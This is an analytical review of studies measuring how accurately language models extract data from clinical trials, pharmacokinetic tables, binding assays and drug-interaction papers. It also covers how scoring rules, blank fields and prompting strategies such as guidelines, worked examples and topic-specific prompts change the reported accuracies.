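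But the same change lowered accuracy on the numeric fields of the insomnia trials from 72.3% to 54.9%. Many fields on the insomnia form did not apply to a given trial, and on its second pass GPT-4o returned a value for 97% of the fields that reviewers had left empty. The psoriasis trials had few missing items, so this tendency barely affected accuracy there. A method tuned only on complete records could therefore add many values to a real review where fields should be empty.

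Oami and colleagues had three models from 2024 extract data from the 36 studies behind five questions in the Japanese sepsis guidelines. When the models made errors, they usually left information out. The table shows the share of fields without errors, averaged over three sessions.

| Model | Background (14 items per study) | Outcomes, such as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
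| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |

Part of the gap between the columns comes from the scoring, which was stricter for outcome numbers than for background descriptions. But most of the outcome errors were missing values. In its first session, Gemini failed to return 136 of the 208 outcome values, although all of them were in the files. Fabricated values made up 4% to 10% of the outcome errors, depending on the model. So many values were missing or inconsistent that Oami and colleagues could not build comparable meta-analyses from the models' data. Li and colleagues also conclude that models are not yet reliable enough for work that requires complete data, although changing the prompt can affect how much a model leaves out.

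Claude Sonnet 4 did better in *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* (Lloyd, Del Sol Calderon and colleagues, November 2026), which used it to extract data from 220 meta-analyses. An umbrella review summarises other reviews, so the extracted items included the number of studies pooled and the combined effect. The team refined the prompt over several rounds and decided to rely on the model if it was at least 90% accurate. Two people then checked 25 randomly chosen papers, and 998 of the 1,075 fields (92.8%) were right.

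| Field | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 96.7% |
| Effect estimate | 94.6% |
| Confidence interval | 91.3% |
| Number of studies | 90.2% |

The checked papers had an average of 43 fields each. If the same error rate held in the 195 papers not checked this way, their data would contain about 600 wrong fields. The items were also easier to extract than those in a trial report, because a meta-analysis usually presents its main pooled result prominently, often in the abstract.

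Claude also answered a standard set of questions about the quality of each meta-analysis, and 371 of the 384 answers checked (96.6%) were right. Accuracy can therefore be high even on tasks that require judgement. Clear criteria probably help, and so do questions where most of the answers are the same. For example, Claude rated 209 of the 220 meta-analyses as failing to take the risk of bias in their studies into account when interpreting the results, so always answering "no" to that question would score well.

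### GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 against a panel of experts

In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared language models with experts on questions that require judgement and have no single correct answer. Three experts read each of 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people, and answered questions about each paper's relevance, reliability and evidence. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of each answered the same questions.

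The researchers measured whether adding a model to the panel lowered agreement. For a multiple-choice question, they calculated agreement as the share of rater pairs that gave the same answer. If two experts choose A and one chooses B, one of the three pairs matches, for a score of 0.33. A model that chooses A raises the score to 0.50, because three of the six pairs now match. A model that chooses B leaves it at 0.33, with two matches in six, so siding with the dissenting expert does not lower the score.

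On multiple-choice questions, both GPT-5 models raised agreement. The Gemini models left it unchanged and tended to agree with the dissenter. Across all question types, the GPT-5 models had no detectable effect on agreement, while the Gemini models lowered it, mainly because they were too lenient. For example, one paper compared mouse populations with breast cancer rates, which is weak evidence, but one Gemini model found that it met eight of the ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and the other found that it met all ten.

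The three experts' free-text answers often covered different points, so Kokkas and colleagues merged them into one reference answer for each of 75 questions. Each model left something out of 64 to 68 answers, but a single expert would also fall short of the three combined. Between 51 and 62 of each model's answers included correct information that no expert had mentioned. The two large models made no unsupported statements. The small Gemini made them in two answers and the small GPT-5 in seven, including a claim that a study had no proper controls when it did.

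All the models were poor at noticing when a paper contradicted itself. A researcher had found 13 contradictions, such as numbers that differed between the text and a table. With the full papers, GPT-5 and the small Gemini each found one of the 13, and the other two models found none. When the researchers supplied only the passages that contained the contradictions, GPT-5 found 12, the small Gemini 11 and the small GPT-5 nine. (Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results in this test.)

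Kokkas and colleagues blame the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but they had chosen models whose windows could hold the whole paper and the questions. More likely, the models overlooked details in a long document while answering dozens of other questions. Supplying the right passage also makes the task much easier, because it narrows the search to a place where something is wrong. The result is still useful for reviewers, because when an item is scattered across a paper, the difficulty is likewise in finding the numbers, which are easy to compare once someone has put them side by side.

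The title's claim that the models match experts applies to the questions that three experts answered. For contradictions and other factual items, only one person gave the human answers, so the study has no expert error rate to compare with the models'.

### Why the headline accuracies differ

Before most of these tests, Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) collected peer-reviewed comparisons of models with human reviewers published up to January 2025, in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*. Five of the comparisons, by teams led by Gartlehner, Konet, Jensen, Felizardo and Khraisha, covered data extraction. In these studies, the models got wrong or missed 4% to 31% of items, with a median of 14%.

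| Study | Model | Papers | Items wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues | Claude 2 | 10 | 4% |
| Konet and colleagues | Claude 2 | 10 | 4% |
| Konet and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 10 | 31% |
| Jensen and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 11 | 8% |
| Felizardo and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 25 | 12% |
| Khraisha and colleagues | GPT-4 | 30 | 15% to 19%, by type of paper |

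The median is based on less evidence than it seems to be, and all of the models are now old. Khraisha's three groups of papers count as separate results, and the two Claude 2 results, each with six errors, appear to come from the same ten psoriasis trials that Kataoka and colleagues later used. Those ten trials alone produced error rates of 4% and 31% with two models, and 16% and 4% with GPT-4o under two procedures. Clark and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, including some on other tasks, and rated many as having a high or unclear risk of bias, often because researchers knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts during the test.

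Accuracy scores can depend as much on which fields are extracted as on which model is used. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, criticise a trial in which Ishikane and colleagues reported 100% accuracy for o3. The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled in seven fields, such as theme, time and place. Challener and O'Horo point out that all seven could be filled in from the abstract and that none covered an effect size or a denominator.

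A field's content matters more than its format. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), fields with a single answer from a list scored higher than fields that allowed several, but the multiple-answer fields included matters of interpretation, such as a disease model's assumptions and limitations. Free-text fields did surprisingly well, probably because they held plain facts such as a country or software platform.

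Scoring rules differ just as widely. Sulaimanov and colleagues required an exact match in their neuroimaging benchmark, while Vivekanantha and colleagues accepted equivalent wording in their knee study and put incomplete answers in a separate category. Ahuja and colleagues had a language model rate each value 0, 0.5 or 1 for correctness and again for completeness, then averaged the two ratings. A correct but half-complete answer would score 0.75 under Ahuja's rule, count as partially correct under Vivekanantha's and score zero under Sulaimanov's.

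Then there is the treatment of blanks. Suppose a form has 100 fields and the paper contains values for 60 of them.

| What the model did | Fields |
|---|---|
| Gave the right value | 45 |
| Gave a wrong value | 10 |
| Left the field blank although the paper has a value | 5 |
| Left the field blank, correctly | 38 |
| Filled in a value that the paper does not contain | 2 |

Kataoka and colleagues' formula for accuracy counts correct blanks as successes, which gives 83% (83 out of 100). The model got 75% of the 60 available values right, and 79% of the 57 values it returned were right. An evaluator who dropped the five omissions from the count would report 87%. All four figures describe the same output, and a reader who sees only "accuracy" cannot tell which one it refers to.

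Blank cells make up a large part of some real forms. Ahuja and colleagues tested a system of agents, which were copies of an open-weight model that searched the trial reports in different ways. Their combined accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for one pass by the same model. But about 48% of the cells in the table were ones that both extracting agents had left empty, mostly correctly. Based on the published review of those cells, the system was about 94% accurate on them and about 90% accurate on the rest, which are the cells a meta-analysis would mostly use.

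## Extracting drug measurements from tables

Pharmacologists publish most of their measurements in tables, where the meaning of a number depends on its row and column headings. Three of the most common measurements come from pharmacokinetics, the study of how the body takes up, distributes and removes a drug. The half-life is the time the drug's concentration takes to fall by half. Clearance is the volume of blood the body clears of the drug in a given time. The area under the curve (AUC) is the drug's concentration added up over time, a measure of total exposure.

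All three vary with the species, the dose and the route of administration. *Automated Extraction of Pharmacokinetic Parameters from Structured XML Scientific Articles* (Ampadi Ramachandran, Tell and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table on goats that swallowed eprinomectin, a drug against worms. At 0.5 mg/kg the AUC was 17.6 in blood plasma and 6.6 in milk, and at 1 mg/kg it was 45.3 and 13.9. Doubling the dose raised the plasma AUC to about 2.6 times its original value, so a reader cannot work out a missing dose from the AUC by simple proportion. Another table in the paper gives the half-life of a bone drug called SuBP after an injection of 1 mg/kg. It was 22 minutes when the drug was injected in one solution and 173 minutes in a more dilute one. A record with only the drug, dose and route would contain two half-lives that seem to contradict each other.

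The unit matters as much as the number. Half-lives in these tables appear in minutes, hours and days, and clearances in L/h, mL/h/kg and mL/min/kg. A clearance of 1 L/h/kg equals 16.7 mL/min/kg, so a value recorded without its unit could be wrong by that factor. Potency values, which express the amount of a compound needed to produce an effect, also depend on the laboratory test, or assay, used to measure them.

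### A swap under a merged header

Suppose a paper on an invented antibiotic contains this table, where each top-row heading is a merged cell spanning two columns.

| | Injection 5 mg/kg | | Oral 10 mg/kg | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Animal** | **Half-life (h)** | **AUC (mg·h/L)** | **Half-life (h)** | **AUC (mg·h/L)** |
| Goat | 2.1 | 10 | 4.2 | 12 |

Software often converts a table to plain text before a model reads it. A simple conversion puts a merged heading in its first column and leaves the second one blank:

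```
,Injection 5 mg/kg,,Oral 10 mg/kg,
Animal,Half-life (h),AUC (mg·h/L),Half-life (h),AUC (mg·h/L)
Goat,2.1,10,4.2,12
```

Two columns are now named "Half-life (h)", and only the position of the commas shows which route each belongs to. A model that loses track of the position can return the following.

| Route and dose | Half-life in the paper | Half-life in the extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, 5 mg/kg | 2.1 h | 4.2 h |
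| Oral, 10 mg/kg | 4.2 h | 2.1 h |

Both records are wrong even though the model copied both numbers correctly. A text search would not expose the errors, just as it would not expose the misplaced 1.4 in the metformin example.

### How AutoPK works

In *AutoPK*, Sholehrasa, Ghanaatian and colleagues (2025) built a system for extracting pharmacokinetic data from tables. Several of them work with the Food Animal Residue Avoidance Databank (FARAD), a US programme that advises on how long to wait after treating an animal before its meat or milk is safe to consume. FARAD's staff have copied pharmacokinetic data by hand for more than 40 years.

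The team collected 1,522 tables from 1,088 articles and annotated 605 of them. They used five as solved examples in the prompts, 180 for tuning the system and 420 for testing it. About 62% of the tables had a single header row, 26% had several and 12% had blocks of rows grouped under labels such as a species.

The tables contained 338 different names for half-life, 602 for AUC and 370 for clearance. Some are variants of the same term, such as "T1/2" and "Elimination Half-Life", but others refer to different quantities. One of Ampadi Ramachandran and colleagues' tables, on the painkiller meloxicam in goats, lists three half-lives: 0.53 hours for the phase in which the drug spreads through the body, 9.96 hours for the slower elimination phase, and 6.07 hours calculated from the rate of removal from the blood. A system that labels all three "half-life" loses these distinctions, even if it copies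 each number correctly.

AutoPK first copies each merged heading into every column that it spans, which removes the ambiguity in the goat example. Its first stage then finds the names. Google's Gemma 3 27B lists the names for one measurement, and a person removes the false ones. A program compares every table cell *c* with each known name *v* by a similarity score:

Sim(c, v) = 0.6 × Cos(c, v) + 0.2 × Lev(c, v) + 0.2 × Tok(c, v)

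Cos measures how close the two names are in meaning, using vectors from a BERT model. Lev is higher when it takes fewer character changes to turn one name into the other, and Tok measures how many words they share. For "T1/2 elim" and "T1/2", Lev is 0.44 and Tok is 0.67, which together add 0.22 to the score. The cell then passes the threshold of 0.69 if Cos is above about 0.78. Gemma confirms or rejects each new name, and accepted names join the list for later comparisons. The confirmation step matters most for precision, which fell from 0.97 to 0.25 when the researchers left it out.

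In the second stage, the program keeps only the table's headings and the rows that contain one of the names. It writes each remaining cell next to its heading, and a model turns this text into a new table with eight columns: measurement, unit, value, drug, route, animal, dose and the material sampled, such as plasma or milk.

For comparison, the researchers gave each model the whole table and asked for the same eight columns. They again supplied five solved examples and tables with the merged headings already copied out, so any gain came from the two stages, not from better headings. The scores are F1 on the 420 test tables.

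| Model | Half-life, direct | Half-life, AutoPK | Clearance, direct | Clearance, AutoPK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 12B | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

AutoPK raised LLaMA's F1 by 0.10 for half-life and 0.21 for clearance. GPT-4o mini gained almost nothing because it already performed well on the full tables. AutoPK is therefore most useful to people who want to run a smaller model themselves. None of the four models is a leading one in late 2026, and a current model may gain as little as GPT-4o mini did.

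The paper's text mistakenly reports that Gemma's F1 for peak concentration rose from 0.46 to 0.90. Those are the half-life scores in its results table, which gives 0.36 and 0.88 for peak concentration.

### What counts as a fabrication or an error

Sholehrasa and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of a model's output that is invented and absent from the original table. They report in the abstract that AutoPK cut Gemma's rate from 60–95% to 8–14%. In the body of the paper, however, 60–95% is the range for Gemma and the smaller Phi together, and Gemma's own rate was 60–70%. The precision scores are consistent with the figures in the body. Used directly, Gemma had a precision of 0.27 to 0.36, so about two-thirds of its output was wrong, while Phi's precision was below 0.10.

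Some of that output was probably not fabricated. The smaller models sometimes took "CL" to mean creatinine level instead of clearance. The scoring rules count every cell in a surplus row as hallucinated, even a creatinine value copied correctly from the table but mislabeled. Filtering out irrelevant rows would prevent this mistake, which may explain much of the improvement.

A swap, by contrast, barely affects the score. The evaluation program matches each extracted row to the most similar row in the reference standard, then compares them cell by cell. In the goat example, the swap would make both records unusable, but each would still have seven of its eight cells correct, with only the half-life wrong. That gives 14 correct cells and two false positives. The paper's rules do not count wrong values as false negatives, so recall is 1.00 and F1 is 0.93, slightly above the best half-life score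 in the table.

The rule for numbers is also lenient. A value counts as correct if its Levenshtein similarity to the reference is above 0.8, so 10587 would pass for 1058.7, a tenfold error, because only one character out of six differs. The paper does not report how often either kind of error occurred, so we can't tell from an F1 of 0.92 how many complete records were correct.

Sholehrasa and colleagues acknowledge that AutoPK can fail when the drug, dose or species is not in the same row as the measurement, because the filter may then discard the measurement. Tables that group their rows in blocks often have this layout. The researchers do not report separate scores for these tables.

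### Tables in XML articles

Many publishers also supply articles as XML, in which tags mark each part of the text and record which rows and columns a merged table cell covers. A program reading the XML therefore does not have to infer the layout from a page image. Ampadi Ramachandran and colleagues, from the group that developed AutoPK, describe a program that uses fixed rules, without a language model, to copy merged headings across the cells they cover and then write each value as a phrase with its measurement, unit, dose and drug.

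They report no accuracy score, but they do describe some of the program's errors. In a table from a cancer trial, the AUC of the drug cediranib, 1058.7 ng·h/ml, appears in a column headed "Clearance", and the program recorded it as a clearance. The program also lost compounds that a paper identified only by number, and it mistook some empty cells for merged ones and filled them with the value from the previous cell. Software without a language model can therefore also misattribute and fabricate values.

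One of their printed examples lists five doses of the drug imidol in rats and the clearance at each dose. Four of the ten numbers differ from the source table, including a dose printed as 7.55 mg/kg instead of 70.55. A program that copies cells should not alter digits, so these errors may have been made when preparing the example.

Checks based on pharmacology can catch errors that a text search misses. A clearance must have a unit of volume per time, which would have exposed the cediranib value. For a drug injected into a vein, there is also an equation that links three of the fields:

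Clearance = dose / AUC

Dividing an oral dose by the area under the concentration-time curve (AUC) gives the apparent clearance, which is higher than the true clearance if only part of the dose reaches the blood. In the imidol table, the highest oral dose was 320.3 mg/kg and the AUC was 6,410 ng·h/ml, which gives a clearance of 50 L/h/kg, but the table lists 540.5. For the injection, the calculated clearance is 19 and the printed value is 110.6. Copying both printed clearances accurately could still put doubtful numbers into a database.

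A system must also choose the right tables. *An automated classification pipeline for tables in pharmacokinetic literature* describes a classifier trained on 2,640 expert-labelled tables, with GPT-4 classifying the uncertain cases. The pipeline reached an F1 above 96% for every class of table, so choosing tables appears to be much easier than extracting data from them.

### Binding and potency values

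Databases such as ChEMBL and BindingDB record how strongly compounds act on proteins. Each record needs the protein, the exact chemical structure of the compound and the measured value. *BioMiner* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test built from 500 papers with 16,457 such records, 72.5% of them from tables. Two sets of annotations for 50 of the papers agreed at an F1 of 0.90. The researchers' own system, based on a fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters, scored as follows.

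| What the system had to get right | F1 |
|---|---|
| The value | 0.857 |
| The compound's structure | 0.606 |
| The protein, the compound's name and the value together | 0.626 |
| The protein, the structure and the value together | 0.323 |

Most of the values were right, but only about a third of the complete records were. Asking for everything in a single request scored almost zero. Much of the difficulty is chemical, because papers often draw the shared core of a series of compounds once and list the parts that vary in a table. The system had to assemble almost half of the structures in the test this way. Smaller general-purpose models did worse in the same system, with Gemini 2.0 Flash scoring 0.272 on complete records and Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 0.088.

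GPT-5 did much better on a narrower task, in which the compound's name was enough. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (Rao, Jalalypour et al., 2026) used it to extract data on drugs that make a cell destroy a chosen protein. The main measurements are the Dmax, the maximum degradation, and the DC50, the concentration that produces half of that maximum. The team tuned the prompt on seven papers about one class of these drugs, then tested it on 15 papers about another class, PROTACs, changing only the name of the class.

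| Field, in the PROTAC papers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DC50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Treatment time for the DC50 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Dmax | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Treatment time for the Dmax | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Concentration for the Dmax | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The conditions were again harder than the values. Rao and colleagues attribute the errors in treatment time partly to their annotators, who recorded a time only if the paper tied it explicitly to the measurement, while GPT-5 sometimes inferred one from the context. But extra times would mainly lower precision, and the low score here is recall. GPT-5 missed about a third of the times that the annotators had recorded. (A study of calcium-binding proteins found a similar gap, with affinity values far more often right than the protein preparation they belonged to.)

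Of 29 PROTAC records the workflow missed, 24 came from one paper, and 21 of those were for five compounds it had skipped in a dense supplementary table. GPT-5 also sometimes confused the DC50 with the EC50, a related measure of potency, and often entered the degradation at a single concentration as the Dmax.

The human-curated databases had the opposite profile. PROTAC-DB contained only 62% of the records that the experts found in the same papers, but the fields in its matching records had a precision of 0.92. Most of its entries lacked the assay or the cell line, and none matched the experts' records when the researchers required both. GPT-5 supplied context that the human curators had left out, though some of it was wrong.

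Even a complete triplet of protein, compound and value may not be enough to compare compounds. *Assay-Aware BindingDB* (2026) notes that BioMiner does not capture the detection technology, binding model or experimental conditions, which determine whether values from different laboratories are comparable. If a chemist ranked compounds by such values, the ranking might reflect differences between the assays rather than between the compounds.

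### Drug interactions and adverse events

Interactions are easier to extract when the task names one side of the pair. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of CYP–Substance Interactions* reports that o3-mini extracted interactions with cytochrome P450 enzymes, which break down many drugs, with a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 0.950. Brokman and colleagues measured an F1 of only 0.43 for interactions between any two drugs. The P450 enzymes form a small family with regular names, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

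A record of a drug interaction usually gives the type of interaction but no quantity. The prompt for drug interactions in *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2025) asks the model to choose from four types: mechanism, effect, advice, or interaction without further detail. None of these includes the dose, so a reader cannot tell from the record whether a combination is dangerous at ordinary doses. The prompt also asks for "drug-target interactions", although its definitions concern pairs of drugs.

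Patient records can provide an independent check on interactions extracted from papers. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Study uses AI to cast light on harmful drug-drug interactions* (2024) describes a search of 160,321 articles with older language-processing software. The researchers found 111 interactions linked to severe reactions and compared them with the records of more than 3.4 million patients. They confirmed nine that were missing from DrugBank, a large drug-interaction database, including one between methadone and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. The search shows that literature mining can find interactions missing from a database, but it does not show how many the software missed.

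Extracting adverse events from trial papers is more like extracting half-lives, because the extractor needs a count, its denominator and the right treatment group. An adverse event is any medical problem that follows the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* distinguishes it from an adverse drug reaction, which the drug is suspected of causing. A model that records every event as a reaction adds a causal claim that the trial did not make.

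For *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics*, four researchers recorded serious events and severe ones (grade 3 or higher) separately for each group, from both the first and the updated report of each cancer trial, and a second person checked every trial. A number from the wrong report or the neighbouring row would look plausible, and Xu and colleagues found many such mistakes in human extractions of harms. Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 in *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, but their results are weak evidence about this task because a patient's notes describe one person's events and contain no group totals.

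### Dosing and food safety

A swapped half-life could matter on a farm. Suppose a vet wants to wait until the invented antibiotic falls to 1% of its starting concentration, which takes about 6.6 half-lives. For goats treated by mouth, the correct wait is 28 hours. Using the swapped half-life of 2.1 hours, the vet would wait only 14 hours, when 10% of the drug would remain. This example only illustrates the size of the error, since real withdrawal periods depend on residues in meat and milk and on legal limits.

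Sholehrasa and colleagues argue that extraction errors can lead to wrong doses, unsafe withdrawal times and harmful reactions, but they report no case of this. They also write that adverse drug events cost more than $42 billion in 2017. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* gives $42 billion as the estimated yearly cost of medication errors worldwide. Neither figure measures harm from wrong numbers in a literature database.

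Automatically extracted values are already used for prediction. *Machine learning-based unified models for predicting drug clearance* describes a data set that a program compiled from tables in XML articles, with the drug, dose, route, animal and clearance in each row. If an AUC entered such a data set as a clearance, as happened with cediranib, it could distort predictions for other drugs. A unit check would remove that record but would not catch a swapped route.

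## What better prompts, fine-tuning and newer models change

A model can get an item wrong because it misread the paper, or because its instructions left out a rule that the annotators followed. A more capable model should misread less often, but it would still lack the missing rule.

Zhao and Goto found that some of GPT-4's mistakes departed from the annotation guidelines and others were errors of reasoning. In one abstract, GPT-4 marked every disease except "pineal and retinal tumours", which the NCBI guidelines count because they cover families of diseases as well as single ones. In another, it marked "deficiency", which the guidelines exclude when it stands alone. It also returned "Parkinson's disease (PD)" as one mention where BC5CDR has two. A doctor who had never seen the guidelines could easily make the same choices. No guideline would have prevented the errors of reasoning. In one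 of those cases, GPT-4 answered correctly in ordinary prose but incorrectly when it had to fill in a fixed format.

### Annotation guidelines in the prompt

Guidelines specify where a name ends and which label it gets, so adding them to the prompt should reduce boundary and type errors. It should also reduce omissions caused by unclear instructions about which names to mark. Zhao and Goto first pasted whole guidelines, 5 to 16 pages long, into GPT-4o's prompt. The improvement was negligible, possibly because the model made poor use of such a long text.

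They then gave GPT-4o the rules in stages. For relations in BioRED, they divided the guidelines into sections by type of entity pair. GPT-4o used one section to decide which pairs were related and another to choose the type of relation, then checked its answer against the special cases. For entity names, it drafted annotations from a short summary of the rules, then checked them against the full guidelines.

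Zhao and Goto also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning before it produced the formatted answer. The model can then use the written reasoning to compute its answer, which it can't do if it has to start with the finished list. The table shows F1 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Task | Short instructions | With reasoning | With reasoning and guidelines | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
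| Chemicals, BC5CDR | 0.775 | 0.850 | 0.902 | 0.940 |
| Diseases, BC5CDR | 0.519 | 0.684 | 0.760 | 0.866 |
| Diseases, NCBI corpus | 0.676 | 0.757 | 0.810 | 0.897 |
| Chemical–disease relations, BC5CDR | 0.618 | 0.741 | 0.781 | 0.650 |
| Relations, BioRED | 0.274 | 0.406 | 0.567 | 0.589 |

Reasoning and guidelines together closed 61% to 77% of the gap to the trained model on entity names. For BC5CDR diseases, the guidelines raised recall from 0.622 to 0.789 and lowered precision slightly, from 0.761 to 0.733, so they mainly led GPT-4o to mark names it had been leaving out.

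GPT-4o beat the trained model on BC5CDR relations, but that model was a weak baseline. Zhao and Goto trained it themselves because they found no published BERT result, and their first version predicted "no relation" almost every time.

In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), Kim, Kim and Aizawa used newer models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families to mark names in the NCBI corpus, BC5CDR and BioRED. Including guidelines in the prompt improved the annotations, and reasoning models did better with the guidelines than other models. The researchers then tried to improve the guidelines by copying the way annotation teams practise on a sample. A model annotated ten abstracts with known answers, and a program identified the most common type of disagreement. The model added a rule to the guidelines to prevent that disagreement and annotated the abstracts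 again, repeating the process until the score stopped rising.

In one disagreement, the model had skipped the conditions in lists such as "patients with anaemia, lymphadenopathy and rash" because it treated them as mere symptoms. Its new rule was to mark each one. The revised guidelines gave better results on 100 other abstracts, although Kim and colleagues still see substantial room for improvement. In pilot tests, smaller models followed the revised rules erratically and did not improve consistently.

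A rule that the guidelines omit is harder to supply. For chemicals, Zhao and Goto had a model compare its answers with the correct labels and rewrite its own prompt to reduce the differences. This raised F1 only from 0.809 to 0.825, at a high computing cost. Many of the rewritten prompts contained irrelevant advice, such as to use a different text format, and others just restated the statistics of the mismatch. (Models can also write an entire prompt from scratch, an approach that *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) compares with an expert's prompt.)

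### Worked examples, fixed or chosen for each text

Worked examples can convey an unwritten convention. If three sample abstracts have "PD" marked separately from "Parkinson's disease", the model can copy the pattern. Examples should therefore reduce boundary errors and wrongly formatted answers.

Prompt examples similar to the new text should work better than random ones, because they are more likely to contain the same kinds of names. Ge, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models*, tested this with GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. For each new text, a program searched a collection of annotated texts and put the most similar ones in the prompt. Compared with the same number of random examples, the best search method raised average F1 by 8.8 points with five examples and by 6.9 points with ten. The simplest method, which counts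 shared words and gives rare words more weight, did best with five examples.

The collection of annotated texts does not have to be large. With Llama 3 and five examples per prompt, F1 on BC5CDR was 75.1 when the program chose the examples from 50 texts and 78.5 when it chose from 200. Choosing from the whole training set added little more. The averages cover three data sets of papers, one of hospital notes and one of Reddit posts.

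Ge and colleagues also tested a fuller fixed prompt. They added a description of the data set, the most common words for each entity type, background from a medical vocabulary, advice based on the model's earlier errors, and worked examples. Together these raised GPT-4's average F1 by 12 points. The vocabulary background helped least and lowered the score on some data sets. The advice came from people who had reviewed the model's mistakes on training texts, so it partly spelled out unwritten conventions.

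Adding more examples to the prompt does not always help. In *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER*, Ye and Mitchell (2026) gave five models between one and ten similar examples each. On the NCBI corpus, GPT-4o's F1 rose steadily from 0.670 with one example to 0.745 with ten. Llama 3.1 8B's F1 appeared to improve from 0.489 to 0.551, but the score left out abstracts for which the model's output was unusable, and their share rose from 4% to 29%. If those abstracts had been counted as failures, Llama's recall would have fallen from about 0.46 to about 0.33.

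Examples can also mislead a model when the corpus is annotated inconsistently, as the NCBI corpus is for convulsions. A model given an example that marks one kind of convulsion could reasonably mark "febrile convulsions" too, but this would count as an error.

### Asking the model to review its answer

Asking the model to check its extraction should mainly reduce omissions, because it can search the paper again for fields it left blank. It could also catch wrong values if the model compares each one with the text.

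Gains from better prompts have been small for most models. Oami and colleagues asked three 2024 models to find problems in their answers and improve them. Accuracy on background items rose by one to three percentage points. On outcome numbers, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 27.8% to 63.0%, but it had left out most of the values with the original prompt. The other two models got worse in the first session. Out of 208 outcome values, the number missed rose from 62 to 77 for ChatGPT-4o and from 26 to 41 for Claude 3 Sonnet. The review also more than doubled the time per paper.

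Oami and colleagues also tried the phrase "Let's think step by step", which changed accuracy on background items by about one point in either direction. Zhao and Goto got much larger gains by having the model reason in a separate step before any formatting, so the phrase alone is probably not enough.

The difference between the two studies also suggests why general review prompts achieve so little. GPT-4o improved when it checked a draft against written rules that named specific mistakes. An instruction to "find problems" gives the model no new information about what counts as a problem. In the insomnia trials that Kataoka and colleagues used, a second pass aimed at missing values did change the output, but it also filled in fields that should have stayed empty.

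### Topic-specific prompts and the 58-trial benchmark

A trial may report dozens of outcomes, but a given review uses only a few. Naming those few in the prompt should make the model less likely to omit them.

Li and colleagues compared this remedy with two others on 58 randomised trials from six published meta-analyses, two each on high blood pressure, diabetes and bone conditions. They extracted the reference data from the trial reports rather than copying them from the meta-analyses. Two trained staff checked the data, and medical experts advised on the choice of variables. In April 2025, the researchers gave the papers as PDF files to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3.

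Each model extracted the data in four ways. In the baseline, a generic prompt asked for the study's characteristics and results, with a confidence level and the source section for each value. In self-review, the model received the paper again with its first answer, and had to explain every change. In the combined version, Gemini merged the three models' baseline answers by fixed rules, without seeing the papers. The fourth way used topic-specific prompts, which named the data each meta-analysis needed. The prompt for one on bone density listed three places to measure it and four blood markers of bone turnover.

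The table shows the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Strategy | Recall, GPT-4o-mini | Recall, Gemini | Recall, Grok-3 | Recall, average | Precision, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-specific prompt | +13.5 | +17.2 | +13.9 | +14.8 | −0.8 |
| Combined answers | +14.3 | +3.8 | −0.3 | +5.9 | +2.0 |
| Self-review | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.7 | +1.8 | +0.1 |

Only topic-specific prompts produced recall that differed from the baseline by a statistically significant amount. Combining answers helped GPT-4o-mini most because its own answers were the least complete. Grok-3's answers were already as complete as the merged answer.

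Of roughly 22,000 errors across all models and strategies, 87.8% were missing fields, 10.3% were wrong values, and the rest were vague answers and wrong units. Recall varied most for statistical results, the numbers that go into a meta-analysis, ranging from 0.21 to 0.76 depending on the model and strategy. Recall for judgements about study quality ranged from 0.70 to 0.78, because trials usually report matters such as blinding in standard words. Li and colleagues use such differences to sort fields into three tiers of automation.

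Much of the baseline's poor recall came from incomplete instructions. The reference contained only the measurements that the meta-analyses had used, and the generic prompt did not identify them. A real review team decides on its outcomes in advance and would put them in the prompt, so the topic-specific scores are a fairer measure of what a team could expect. Even with topic-specific prompts, the models missed about a quarter of the statistical results. Some of these were in charts, which Li and colleagues did not study separately. They also report that every file fit within a limit of 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words, which is short for a trial report. Unless that figure is a mistake, the models may have received incomplete papers, which would have made some omissions unavoidable.

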